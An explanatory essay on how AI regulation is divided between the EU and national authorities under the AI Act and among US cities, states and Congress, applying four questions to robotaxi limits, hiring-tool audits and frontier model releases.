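The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets mostly the same rules for all 27 member countries but divides enforcement by subject between the EU and national authorities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and does so through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

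EU lawmakers and officials also tried to settle some of the cases where it is hard to separate a model from its use. If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office can supervise the system too. Under Commission guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

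The EU's AI Act lets national governments make some choices. A country may give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI. Its police may use live facial recognition in public places only if national law allows it, and only within the Act's limits.

A national authority that finds an AI system dangerous can also restrict it in its own country first and then notify the other countries. If neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months, the other countries must act against the system too. If either objects, the Commission decides. This procedure helps protect people across the EU from a danger that one country finds, without letting that country impose a mistaken ban on the rest.

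The two parts of the system are at different stages. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply the same day, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

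Many governments had also missed an August 2025 deadline for choosing their enforcement authorities. Europe therefore has a detailed design to study but few results yet, especially from national enforcement.

### Four questions for three AI rules

The right way to divide authority depends on the rule, and four questions help to choose it: who is harmed if the rule is too weak, who bears its burdens, whether those people have a vote, and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. The table applies these questions to city limits on robotaxis, a state audit of hiring tools, and conditions on releasing a frontier model.

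| Question | Robotaxi limits | Hiring audit | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people on nearby roads | Applicants, some in other states | Potentially anyone, including people abroad |
| Who bears the cost? | The company and local riders, sometimes riders elsewhere | Employers and software vendors, and perhaps their customers elsewhere | Developers, and users everywhere who wait for the model |
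| Do they have a vote? | Most residents do, but commuters and visitors do not | Many applicants do, but noncitizens and people in other states do not | Few do if one state decides, most American adults do if Congress decides |
| Can anyone reverse a mistake? | The city can change the limit but cannot undo an injury | The state can change the audit, and courts can partly compensate applicants | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not weights it has published |
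| Suggested arrangement | Local limits on places and hours, national rules on vehicle software | A national audit format, with states free to require more | A national minimum, with states free to require extra reports |

The answers support giving cities some control over where and when robotaxis drive, but many cities don't have it. Texas took this power from its cities in 2017. In August 2023, California regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid rides in San Francisco, although city officials complained that the cars had obstructed firefighters. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

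The city's officials knew more than anyone in Washington about blocked fire engines, but one crash does not prove that the city should have had the final say. If every suburb set different operating hours for the vehicles, a passenger might be unable to cross a metropolitan area, so the state has a reason to coordinate local limits. Vehicle software should follow a national rule because the same fault or repair can reach every city.

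The case for a state hiring audit is less clear. Rejected applicants may be able to vote, but they seldom know whether biased software affected the decision. A national format would let a vendor use one set of calculations in every state and help researchers compare the results. Congress should be slower to standardize the audit's content, because nobody has shown that New York City's version made hiring fairer. States could first try different requirements while enforcing the common format themselves.

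For a frontier model, all four answers favor a national rule, especially before a developer publishes the weights. Officials have more options if the developer runs the model on its own computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock notes that, in practice, the ban required the company to withdraw the model from the public.

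A state could still require an extra report without greatly burdening people elsewhere. If it required its own approval before a release, a developer could block the model only in that state, which would mostly affect the state's residents, or wait for approval, which would delay the model for everyone. Congress would therefore have a good reason to forbid separate state approvals once it had a working national system. Forbidding them earlier would remove a possible safeguard before there was anything to replace it.
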